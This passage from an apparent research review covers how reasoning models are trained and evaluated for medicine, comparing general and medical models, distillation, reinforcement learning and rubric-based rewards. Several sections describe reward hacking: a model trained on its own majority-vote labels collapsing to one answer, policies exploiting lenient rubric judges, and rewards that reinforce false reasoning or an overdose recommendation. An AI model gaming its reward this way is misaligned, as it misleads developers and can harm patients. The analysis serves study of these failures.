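Other comparisons also found small gains. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) tested three open models on long medical conversations, and turning on reasoning added between 3 and 6 points on average. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found only small improvements in accuracy when Qwen models reasoned about questions from MedQA and a second medical dataset. With reasoning on, the models were also a little less likely to decline to answer when that was an option. This could be a disadvantage in medicine if the extra answers are wrong.

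Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, let two small models decide whether a question needed reasoning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, produced 47% less text on PubMedQA than when it always reasoned, and its accuracy barely changed (72.8% against 73.2%). On MedQA, which has many more patient cases, its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.6%. When Zhan and colleagues asked the same model for reasoning of a fixed length, accuracy peaked at around 200 to 300 words. Neither model had gone through R1-style training, so the best length for a reasoning model could be quite different.

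These gains are all small compared with those in mathematics, where R1 solved about twice as many AIME 2024 problems as DeepSeek-V3. However, the comparisons measure only how much writing out the reasoning helps with a given answer. A model keeps its training when the trace is turned off, so they wouldn't show whether practice on mathematics and code had improved its medical answers in both modes.

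### General models compared with medical ones

If general reasoning helps in medicine, newer general models should catch up with older models trained specifically on medicine. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results allow such a comparison with MedGemma, Google's medical model:

| Model | Released | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | June 2026 | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 87.8 |
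| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 87.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | May 2025 | 92.0 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | February 2026 | 91.9 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | March 2026 | 91.9 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 77.2 |

Qwen 3.5 9B is a third of MedGemma's size and does equally well on MedQA, but it is 5.6 points behind on MedMCQA, which mostly tests recall. A small general model can apparently reason through many exam cases while lacking facts that a larger, medically trained model has. MedGemma's advantage may come from its size as much as from its medical training. MedGemma also depended more on the answer choices, losing 37.6 points without them, compared with an average of 31.3 for the twelve models.

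Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Alibaba's general Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0% over eight medical and science tests, compared with 61.3% for the best of 13 medical models. A new general model can therefore be a better choice than an older medical one. The medical models all started from older general models, so the result doesn't show that their medical training was useless.

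The advantage was much smaller on real hospital records. Qwen3-8B scored 20 points higher than the earlier Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MedQA, but only 3 points higher on MR-Bench (43.6% against 40.4%). The best medical model nearly matched Qwen3-8B on MR-Bench, at 43.3%. Qwen3-8B also had newer pretraining, so we can't attribute all of its 20-point lead on MedQA to better reasoning.

Medical training can still greatly improve open-ended answers. NAVER's KMed-31B is Gemma 4 31B with additional medical training. With reasoning on, it scores 51.5 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 23.8 for the original model, and outscores every general model in NAVER's comparison.

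## What does training on medical reasoning data add?

Training on medical reasoning data clearly raises small models' exam scores. But much of the gain seems to come from getting a model to use knowledge it already has. Newer general models often score just as well without this training.

### From an exam question to a reward

Medicine has many exam questions with known answers, so developers could adapt methods from mathematics once they had a way to check responses. Chen, Cai and colleagues published an early attempt, HuatuoGPT-o1, in December 2024, a month before R1. *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its training set had about 40,000 problems. Chen and colleagues made these by removing the answer options from MedQA and MedMCQA questions. GPT-4o wrote reasoning traces for about 20,000 of them, revising each trace with feedback from a verifier, and the model was trained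 on the traces by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Chen and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning with PPO, using a 3-billion-parameter model to judge the answers.

One exam question that could go through this process appears in *Eliciting Medical Reasoning with Knowledge-enhanced Data Synthesis* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It describes a newborn with rapid breathing, cold feet, weak pulses in the legs and a heart murmur, and asks which of five substances would help. The answer is prostaglandin E1, which keeps open the ductus arteriosus, a vessel that normally closes soon after birth. The baby probably has a narrowed aorta, so blood reaches the legs through this vessel.

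To make this an open problem, a developer removes the five options and keeps "prostaglandin E1" as the reference answer. Suppose a model then writes four traces:

| Reasoning | Answer | Reward for an exact match | Reward from a model that checks meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The aorta is narrow, so the vessel must stay open | Prostaglandin E1 | 1 | 1 |
| The aorta is narrow, so the vessel must stay open | Alprostadil | 0 | 1 |
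| The vessel should have closed, and prostaglandin E1 closes it | Prostaglandin E1 | 1 | 1 |
| The vessel should have closed, and indometacin closes it | Indometacin | 0 | 0 |

Alprostadil is the drug name for prostaglandin E1, so an exact comparison wrongly rejects the second answer. A model that checks meaning can accept it.

Neither check catches the third trace, which reaches the right answer through a false claim. With GRPO and the rewards in the last column, the three accepted traces each get an advantage of +0.58, and the fourth, the indometacin trace, gets −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the false claim as strongly as the sound reasoning. It also discourages the fourth trace's true statement that indometacin closes the vessel. A model that learned the false claim could recommend prostaglandin E1 for a premature baby whose vessel needs to close.

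Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Med-REFL*, warn that distillation can teach this kind of flawed logic when developers select traces only by their final answers. The risk is greater with multiple-choice questions.

### How the methods differ

| Model | Starting model | Training data | Training | What earns a reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and others | 40,000 open problems | SFT, then PPO | An answer the verifier accepts |
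| m1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32B | 1,000 or 23,000 traces from R1 | SFT | No reward |
| MedReason | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33,000 traces from GPT-4o | SFT | No reward |
| AlphaMed | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 70B | 19,000 exam questions | GRPO | The right option |
| BioMed-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23,000 traces from R1, 7,627 exam questions | SFT, then GRPO | The right option |
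| MedSSR | Qwen3-8B-Base, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43,000 synthetic and 43,000 real questions | GRPO in two stages | The model's own majority answer, then the right option |

To train m1, Huang and colleagues collected 196,000 questions and removed every one that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer. R1 attempted the remaining 38,000, and the researchers kept the 23,000 traces that reached the right answer. Training on these traces raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten tests from 51.3% to 60.3%. The HuatuoGPT-o1 model of the same size scored 57.5%.

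**MedReason and ReasonMed.** GPT-4o wrote the reasoning traces for MedReason using a knowledge graph, a database of links between medical concepts such as diseases and symptoms. ReasonMed, a 2025 dataset of 370,000 examples, drew on several models instead. On 11 tests, the published MedReason model scored 53.8%, while a version that Thapa and colleagues retrained without the leaked test questions scored 50.4%. The leaked questions may explain part of the difference.

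*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model called AlphaMed without any example reasoning traces. The model attempted each question eight times and received a reward of 1 for choosing the right option in the required format, and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy on MedQA rose from 58.7% to 76.2%, and its average across six tests rose from 50.8% to 61.4%. It also began to number its reasoning steps, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so.

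That gain may be overstated. Step-by-step prompting raises Llama's scores considerably, and Liu and colleagues don't mark their Llama baseline as using it. On a similar set of benchmarks, Yang and colleagues found a gain of only 5.6 points, from an average of 46.7% for Llama to 52.3% for AlphaMed. AlphaMed was still slightly ahead of HuatuoGPT-o1 (50.8%) and MedReason (50.3%).

Thapa and colleagues trained BioMed-R1 on m1's 23,000 traces, after putting a wrong answer at the start of about a quarter of them so that the model had to reject it and think again. They then used GRPO on 7,627 difficult questions that their classifier had labelled reasoning-heavy. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.6%, or 56.4% when the researchers put a wrong answer at the start of its response.

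The second score compares well with that of HuatuoGPT-o1, which falls to 45.2% in the same test. However, one of the training sentences is almost identical to one in the test, and the suggested answer is wrong in both, so the model may simply have learned to reject any answer introduced this way. A fairer test would sometimes suggest the correct answer.

For **MedSSR**, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write new questions from pairs of existing ones, sometimes adding reference text about a rare disease. The model being trained then answered each new question several times, and its most common answer became the label. Training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on these questions and then on real ones raised its average score on rare-disease questions from 62.5% to 73.4%. Training on real questions alone raised it to 67.5%, but used half as much data.

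A model trained on labels drawn from its own answers can learn to earn reward without answering correctly. When Li and colleagues set the labels by a new vote among the model's answers at every training step, the model learned to give the same answer each time, so its reward rose to the maximum while its accuracy fell. Setting the labels once, before training, prevented this.

Eight physicians reviewed 200 of the labelled questions and marked only one as wrong. This is surprisingly good for labels from a model that averages 56% on real medical tests. The synthetic questions are probably much easier than the real ones, or the reviewers missed some errors.

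Small differences between these models' scores mean little when the scores come from different papers. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 72.6% on MedQA when Liu and colleagues tested it and 77.8% when Li and colleagues did.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both?

Thapa and colleagues compared these options on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with a planted wrong answer |
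| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.4 | 29.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 54.3 | 37.3 |
| SFT on m1's traces | 56.1 | 45.3 |
| SFT on m1's traces and 7,627 more | 56.8 | 41.5 |
| SFT on m1's traces, then reinforcement learning on the 7,627 questions | 58.8 | 47.2 |

Using both worked best. The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same extra questions. With those questions, reinforcement learning scored 2 points higher than fine-tuning and made the model harder to mislead. The choice of questions mattered less. Difficult questions that mostly tested recall gave 58.2%, and a random selection of difficult questions gave 58.1%.

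AlphaMed's success seems to conflict with the poor result for reinforcement learning alone, but the difficulty of the questions could explain the difference. Thapa and colleagues trained only on questions that two Qwen models got wrong or that Llama got right at most half the time. On questions this hard, more of the rewarded answers are lucky guesses. AlphaMed used a range of difficulties. Liu and colleagues found that training only on the hardest questions helped on MedXpertQA, but on the other tests it gave worse results than training on easier questions.

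In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on exam questions, medical calculations and short written answers. The 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat a copy trained with SFT on each of eight medical subjects outside the training data. In professional medicine, for example, it scored 58.7% and the SFT copy scored 42.9%. How far this result applies to SFT in general depends on the examples the copy was trained to imitate.

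For a small model, the best-supported approach is to fine-tune on traces from a strong reasoning model and then apply reinforcement learning. Developers without a suitable teacher model can reasonably use reinforcement learning alone, as long as the training data includes questions the model can sometimes solve.

### How much distilled data is enough?

Most of m1's improvement came from little data. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points when trained on 1,000 traces and only 2.6 more when trained on all 23,000. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 60.7% to 68.2% with 1,000 traces, close to the 70.0% scored by the 70-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1.

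Choosing the 1,000 examples carefully also helped. A random selection gave an average of 54.8%, while difficult questions balanced across medical subjects and source datasets gave 56.6%. But the same balanced selection scored 57.8% in Huang and colleagues' main results, so differences of about a point are within the noise.

The quality of the traces matters more. Thapa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on three datasets, with and without the reasoning:

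| Dataset | Teacher | Answers only | Traces and answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | GPT-4o | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| MedReason | GPT-4o | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| m1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 47.8 | 56.1 |

Prompting the model to think step by step, without further training, gave 51.6%, so training on GPT-4o's traces added almost nothing over prompting. Training on R1's traces scored 8.3 points higher than training on the answers alone. R1's traces may have helped more because they are much longer, but the datasets also contain different questions. Having GPT-4o and R1 answer the same questions would separate the effect of the traces from that of the questions.

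### How long should a medical model think?

Huang and colleagues varied the limit on m1's reasoning from 128 to 8,192 tokens. Accuracy improved steadily as the limit rose, then levelled off at about 4,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on most tasks peaked at about 512 tokens, and that longer reasoning reduced accuracy on the easier tasks.

The two experiments measured different things. m1's token limit mainly sets a maximum length for the model's reasoning. Most of m1's training traces are around 1,000 tokens long and few exceed 3,000, so a limit of 128 tokens interrupts the model, while raising the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 affects few answers. The early part of the curve therefore partly reflects the accuracy lost when the model is cut off.

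In Med-U1, the length is a target. During training the model earns an extra reward

$$R_{\text{length}}=\max\left(-1,\ \min\left(1,\ 1-\frac{|l-l^*|}{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

where $l$ is the length of its reasoning, $l^*$ is the length requested and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the reward falls. If the user requests 1,500 tokens for a simple question, the model has to fill the space, which gives it more chances to talk itself out of a correct answer.

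The two studies also tested different model sizes and length ranges. Med-U1's length experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters and stopped at 2,048 tokens, whereas m1 used models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might recover at greater lengths.

Both results are compatible with a model that needs enough length to finish its reasoning but gains nothing from being made to continue. When m1 was about to end its reasoning, Huang and colleagues inserted "Wait" to make it continue. This brought little improvement and sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. In one case, the model trained on 1,000 examples produced the longest trace but still failed, because it lacked the knowledge that the anterior ethmoidal artery, in the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The two stronger m1 models had this knowledge and needed far fewer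 words.

Yang and colleagues measured this more directly by telling a model to rethink MedQA questions it had answered incorrectly. HuatuoGPT-o1 changed its answer 9.5% of the time, and 12.7% of those changes were correct. After it was trained on examples of successful self-correction, it changed its answer 14.2% of the time and 21.5% of the changes were correct, so rethinking still fixed only about 3% of the errors. These questions have five options, so a model that switched at random to one of the other four would be right 25% of the time.

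A high limit that the model doesn't have to fill seems safest. Another option is to let users choose the length. In *ControlMed*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on short, medium and long versions of the same traces, each with its own marker. It averaged 63.8% on their medical tests, almost the same as HuatuoGPT-o1 (63.9%).

### Does medical training carry over to logic and mathematics?

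Yang and colleagues' method, Med-REFL, gives the best evidence on logic. For each MedQA question, a model explores a tree of possible reasoning steps. The value of a step $s$ is

$$v(s)=\frac{N_{\text{correct}}-N_{\text{incorrect}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of paths that continue from that step. If six of eight paths end in the right answer, the value is $(6-2)/8=0.5$. The researchers use these values to find likely errors, then build pairs of traces in which one recovers from an error and the other tries but fails. Training makes the successful trace more likely than the failed one. The 33,000 pairs also include ordinary good and bad reasoning.

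This raised the medical scores of all seven models they tried, by 2.3 points on average. They then gave the Llama model puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie:

| People in the puzzle | Before | After medical training | After training on puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 38.8 | 40.8 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 29.2 | 40.1 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 23.3 |

The average rose by 3 points after medical training and by almost 13 after training on puzzles. Yang and colleagues conclude that self-correction is a transferable skill. The rise after medical training supports this, but most of the gain comes from the three-person puzzles, and scores on the hardest puzzles barely improved. The medical training also included general reasoning pairs, so self-correction may not be the only cause.

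The evidence on mathematics is limited to medical calculations. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCALC-R1*, trained small Qwen models to compute things like drug doses and kidney function from patient notes. They used SFT followed by GRPO, with a reward for the format, another for the formula, and a third for the answer:

$$R_{\text{answer}}=R_{\text{hard}}+e^{-|v-v^*|/\tau}$$

$R_{\text{hard}}$ is positive if the result $v$ is within a clinically acceptable range and negative otherwise. The other term grows as $v$ approaches the exact answer $v^*$, and $\tau$ controls how fast. A stronger model checks the formula, so a response can't earn the full reward by reaching an acceptable number with the wrong method.

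On MedCalc-Bench, a set of 1,048 medical calculations, the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 12.5% to 40.7% after SFT and to 51.3% after reinforcement learning. The test includes kinds of calculation absent from the training data, so some of the skill probably generalises within medicine. The test does not measure competition mathematics, and even within medicine the model got worse at scoring the severity of illness, falling from 16.3% to 8.8%.

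### Knowledge, exam format or reasoning?

In Thapa and colleagues' results, BioMed-R1 scored 14.2 points more than the untrained Llama model. Step-by-step prompting alone added 7.2 points, so about half of the gain did not require training.

Much of the rest probably isn't new knowledge either. Liu and colleagues reached an average of 59.0% by training on only 1,200 MedQA questions, a gain more than three-quarters the size of AlphaMed's full improvement. They also trained a model only on questions that Llama had already answered correctly in all five attempts, and it still outperformed HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. Such questions can make a model more consistent or teach it to present its answer properly, but they can't teach it much medicine.

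MedSSR offers similar evidence. It labels its synthetic questions with the model's own majority vote, which can't supply a fact the model lacks, and GRPO trains only on what the model writes, not on the text of the question. Yet training on the synthetic questions alone raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on general medical tests from 56.4% to 63.7%, slightly more than training on an equal number of real questions did (63.1%). This resembles the result in mathematics where a Qwen model improved when rewarded for giving its own most common answer.

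Models do seem to learn some new knowledge from distilled traces, since R1 states many medical facts as it reasons. That would help explain why m1 did better with 23,000 traces than with 1,000. Even so, Llama scored 52.8% with just the two most similar MedReason examples added to its prompt, more than it did after fine-tuning on the whole dataset.

Training on exam questions can also fail to help with other medical tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter m1 model trained on 1,000 traces scored 2.0% on medical calculations, while the Qwen model it was built from scored 22.7%. Such a low score suggests m1 often ran out of tokens or gave its answer in the wrong form. But on multiple-choice questions about hospital discharge notes, m1 scored 54.0%, compared with Qwen's 39.1%.

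For a small model, general reasoning training does not fully replace medical training. DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 44.9% in Li and colleagues' medical tests, compared with 57.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues also found it 11 points worse on MedQA, but 17 points better on the medical part of GPQA. DeepSeek started from the base version of Llama, which lacks instruction training, and this may partly explain the lower scores.

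### Do specialised models still beat general ones?

In mid-2025, specialised models led only among models of similar size. On Thapa and colleagues' 11 tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of BioMed-R1 scored 64.4%, just ahead of Alibaba's general reasoning model QwQ-32B (63.4%). R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored much higher than both.

Some claims that a small medical model beats a large general one depend on how the researchers ran the general model. Zhang and colleagues report 40.2% for R1 and 57.6% for Med-U1 on MedCalc-Bench, but Wang and colleagues report 74.0% for R1 on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, at least for the models they ran themselves, and a similar limit on R1 could explain much of the gap.

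Similarly, Li and colleagues found Qwen3-8B worse on average than all five medical models they tested, while Ren and colleagues found it better than all 13 in their comparison. A long-reasoning model can lose many points if the test cuts off its output or runs it in the wrong mode, so developers who report beating a general model should also report how many of that model's answers were incomplete.

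General models have since improved a lot. AlphaMed's 70-billion-parameter version scored 87.5% on MedQA, 75.1% on MedMCQA and 80.9% on PubMedQA. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, the general model Qwen 3.5 9B, with about an eighth as many parameters, did better on MedQA and about as well on the other two. Newer models have had more opportunity to see the questions in pretraining, but the comparison gives little reason to choose a specialised model from 2025 for exam questions.

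Training on medical data can still improve a current model. NAVER more than doubled Gemma 4's score on hard health conversations that way. Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model beat R1 on drug doses by 87.5% to 57.5%, though judging from the scores, the test had only about 40 dose questions. Specialised training now looks most worthwhile for small models with a narrow task, and for clinical work that multiple-choice exams don't cover.

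## How can models be trained where answers are hard to check?

R1-Zero made over five million attempts at its training problems, and a program checked every answer. At that scale, a checker's random errors do little harm because they mostly cancel out, but a mistake it keeps repeating is much worse. Whenever an attempt benefits from that mistake, GRPO makes similar attempts more likely, until the model exploits it routinely.

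Treatment plans, legal advice and conversations with patients cannot be checked as reliably as a numerical answer. Two doctors may reasonably choose different drugs for the same patient, and it can take months to find out whether either choice worked. Legal advice depends on where the client lives and on facts the client may not have mentioned. A reply to a worried patient has to be accurate, but it may also need to include a question or tell the patient to go to hospital. Developers have several substitutes for a verifier in these fields, but models can learn to exploit all of them.

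### DeepSeek's helpfulness reward

In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek found that the learned helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, so the company used that reward only in the last 400 steps.

DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected responses in the reward model's training data similar in length, so that length alone would not earn a reward. But if the reward model had any other consistent bias, R1 could still learn to write high-scoring responses that people don't prefer.

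The fall on Codeforces shows that the training harmed reasoning, but it doesn't show that the responses became less helpful, because programming contests don't measure helpfulness. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites more direct evidence from earlier research, which found that training against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score that a better reward model gives the responses.

*DeepSeek-R1* cites writing as a task where a reliable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied mainly on human-annotated examples, and it calls larger-scale reinforcement learning an open challenge.

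### Comparing a response with a reference answer

A judge model can instead compare the response with a trusted answer. DeepSeek used V3 this way to select fine-tuning examples for R1. It instructed V3 to mark a response correct if it matched the reference without any errors or omissions, and incorrect if it had major errors, but these instructions didn't cover a response with only one small omission.

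Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared this method with several others. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, judge rates the response from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| GRPO, judge compares it with a reference answer | 31.7% |
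| GRPO, judge uses a model-written rubric made without the reference | 32.0% |
| GRPO, judge uses a model-written rubric made from the reference | 35.9% |
| GRPO, judge uses a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference raised the score by almost 8 points. A model could exploit this method by stating the expected conclusion alongside bad advice that the judge overlooks. The method can also penalise good answers, for example when the reference names one suitable drug and the response names another.

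### Learned reward models for medicine

Developers can also train a reward model on examples of good and bad medical answers. Zhi, Guo and Li (2025) did this in *MedGR²* for questions about medical images, using four grades of text. Radiologists' original reports scored 10, and versions with some words replaced by synonyms scored 6. Reports with randomly deleted phrases scored 0, and irrelevant or invented responses scored −6. The reward during reinforcement learning was a weighted sum of the reward model's score and a reward for the correct answer. Zhi and colleagues also retrained the reward model as the model answering the questions improved, which should make the reward model harder to exploit.

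Many of the bad examples are garbled or off topic, so the reward model may get little training in detecting a fluent report that puts a tumour in the wrong lung. The separate answer check helps only if the error appears in the answer.

On OmniMedVQA, a large set of questions about medical images, the model scored 85.6% after fine-tuning on data the reward model had selected. Reinforcement learning added only about 2 points. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 81.3%, but this baseline is hard to trust because two baseline models of different sizes have identical scores to two decimal places on six of the eight image types.

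### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric divides the judgement into smaller questions. Each criterion has a weight, and a judge decides whether the response meets it. HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring, which for one response amounts to

$$s=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

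where $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator is the highest possible total. A harmful response can score below zero.

Suppose a patient asks, "I take warfarin, a blood thinner, and my knee hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?" Three models reply:

- Answer A advises against ibuprofen because the combination can cause serious bleeding, and suggests a normal dose of paracetamol.
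- Answer B says that ibuprofen is fine for a few days, but that the patient should watch for black stools.
- Answer C gives the same advice as A, adds the warning signs of bleeding, and recommends 2 grams of paracetamol four times a day.

A simple rubric might score them like this:

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises against ibuprofen | +8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Explains the risk of bleeding | +5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
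| Suggests paracetamol | +4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lists warning signs, such as black stools | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Says that ibuprofen is safe | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Score | | 17/20 = 85% | −5/20 = −25% | 20/20 = 100% |

Answer C gets full marks, but it is dangerous because eight grams of paracetamol a day is twice the usual adult maximum and can cause severe liver damage. If these answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be +0.57, −1.41 and +0.84, so training would reinforce the overdose more strongly than the safe answer. Adding a criterion that took off 10 points for an excessive dose would cut C's score to 50%, but the rubric's author would have to anticipate that error.

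Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write the rubrics for their main medical dataset, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. In the HealthBench experiment, model-written rubrics worked about as well as human-written ones if the model had seen a reference answer. Rubrics written without a reference answer scored only 0.3 points higher than direct comparison with one, a negligible difference. The result was 37.2% with or without the criteria that describe mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a response will contain.

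### How models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics. One copy had a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another had a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same responses against the same rubrics. The researchers looked at the criteria for which a response had newly gained credit, and measured how often all three panel models rejected that credit:

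| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the whole panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at 29.3%, then fell | Reached 31.6%, still rising |

The judges made three kinds of mistake, all about equally common. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, credited something the response had only implied, or accepted a related statement in place of the required one. The strong judge made these mistakes about a seventh as often.

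This casts some doubt on the results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to give rewards during training and to grade their main results. Some of the gains are probably real, though, because in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model with the weak judge lost only a quarter of its HealthBench gain after the peak.

A better judge doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the panel compared responses from before and after training with the strong judge, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions if it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% if it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

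Quality probably fell because these rubrics mostly reward responses for including specified content. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A model can therefore raise its score by adding more claims, even if some are false. The evidence linking the type of criterion to the loss of quality is only correlational, though, and the panel, which judged without a rubric, may have reacted largely to length. But if answers became less factually correct, that would be a serious problem in medicine even if readers otherwise liked the longer answers.

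One proposed remedy is to stop training at the right point. To find that point, Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write responses with the rubric in its input, then measure how much less probable those responses become under the model when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With a weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's own scores kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

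### The best results on HealthBench

*Cura 1T* (2026) reports some of the largest gains. Its developers started from Kimi-K2.6, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it lost points mainly by leaving things out, not by saying anything harmful. They trained it on examples that addressed the missing points:

| Version | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
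| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.3 | 22.2 |
| First round of training | 60.1 | 33.2 |
| Second attempt, with cleaner data | 63.4 | 37.2 |
| Cura 1T | 66.2 | 36.8 |

The developers discarded the first round, although it had raised both averages, because scores on some conversations had fallen sharply, by 25 points on Professional and 51 on Hard. An average can hide such declines, which matter a great deal to the patients affected. Cura 1T's gains also come largely from covering more of the items in the rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that this type of improvement could come with more factual errors. NAVER's KMed-31B scores higher on Hard, at 51.5, but the two models may have been scored by different judges.

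Other work tries to make rubrics cheaper or more reliable. *Health-SCORE* (2026) selects relevant criteria from a reusable set. Used as a reward, the selected criteria outperformed model-written rubrics and were competitive with HealthBench's own. *ClinAlign* (2026) added rubrics for 16,872 questions from real patients, and the trained models improved on HealthBench and on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses the part of HealthBench where doctors agreed on the criteria, such as when to refer someone to emergency care. This makes the reward less noisy but leaves out the questions on which doctors disagree.

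### Rewarding several goals at once

Multiple-choice questions have a checkable answer, but a correct choice doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, tried to reward both with Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), a variant of GRPO with the reward

$$r=10\,r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{reasoning}}+0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

The accuracy reward is 1 for choosing the right option. The reasoning reward is 1 if the response separates its first impression, its analysis and its conclusion in the required format, and 1.5 if the conclusion also refers back to the analysis. The consistency reward discourages irrelevant text and switching between languages.

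None of these rewards checks whether the medical reasoning is true. A model can earn the full reasoning reward for a false analysis if the analysis has the right headings and a cross-reference. Accuracy is weighted by a factor of 10, but the weighting has no effect when all five answers in a group are right. If four of them earn 12 points and one earns 11.5 because it lacks the cross-reference, the advantages are +0.5 and −2.0, and what the model learns from that group depends entirely on format.

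Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MedQA, with and without first fine-tuning it on R1's traces. They then had language models count the patient findings and unsupported claims in each response. On MedMCQA, which the model had not trained on, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Patient findings cited | Unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.8% | 1.42 | 0.40 |
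| GRPO | 49.9% | 1.51 | 0.85 |
| CRPO | 55.1% | 5.36 | 0.64 |
| R1's traces, then GRPO | 48.9% | 2.31 | 0.81 |
| R1's traces, then CRPO | 58.1% | 5.47 | 0.66 |

The model trained with CRPO was more accurate than the one trained with GRPO and made fewer unsupported claims, although the untrained model made the fewest. On MedQA itself, the CRPO model was only about 2 points more accurate. The count of patient findings is suspicious, because many MedMCQA questions don't describe a patient. The model may have learned to present other statements as evidence, or the judges may have counted too generously.

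### Working backwards from a good answer

For essays and reports, good examples are often easier to find than a good reward. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, start with such an example and look for a reasoning trace that could have led to it. For a request $x$ and a good answer $y$, they look for the trace

$$z^*=\arg\min_z \text{PPL}(y\mid x,z)$$

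where PPL is perplexity. A model writes a first plan, then proposes several rewrites of one part at a time. The researchers keep whichever version makes the good answer most probable, and repeat this for the other parts.

The easiest way to make the answer predictable without reasoning is to copy it into the trace, so Wang and colleagues wrote their prompts to discourage copying. Even a trace that doesn't copy the answer is only a plausible account of how someone might have written the text, not a record of how its author did.

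They produced 20,000 traces, mixed them with public reasoning data on mathematics, code and science, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on the combined data. The resulting model, DeepWriter-8B, scored 91.3 on a test of very long writing, compared with 83.2 when they trained on the first plans without the search.

### Law and finance

In law, Guha and colleagues' classifier of Supreme Court opinions could learn from majority votes because each opinion needed only a short label. Open-ended legal and financial writing is harder to judge. DeepWriter offers one case of each, since WritingBench, a test of professional and creative writing, has separate scores for these fields:

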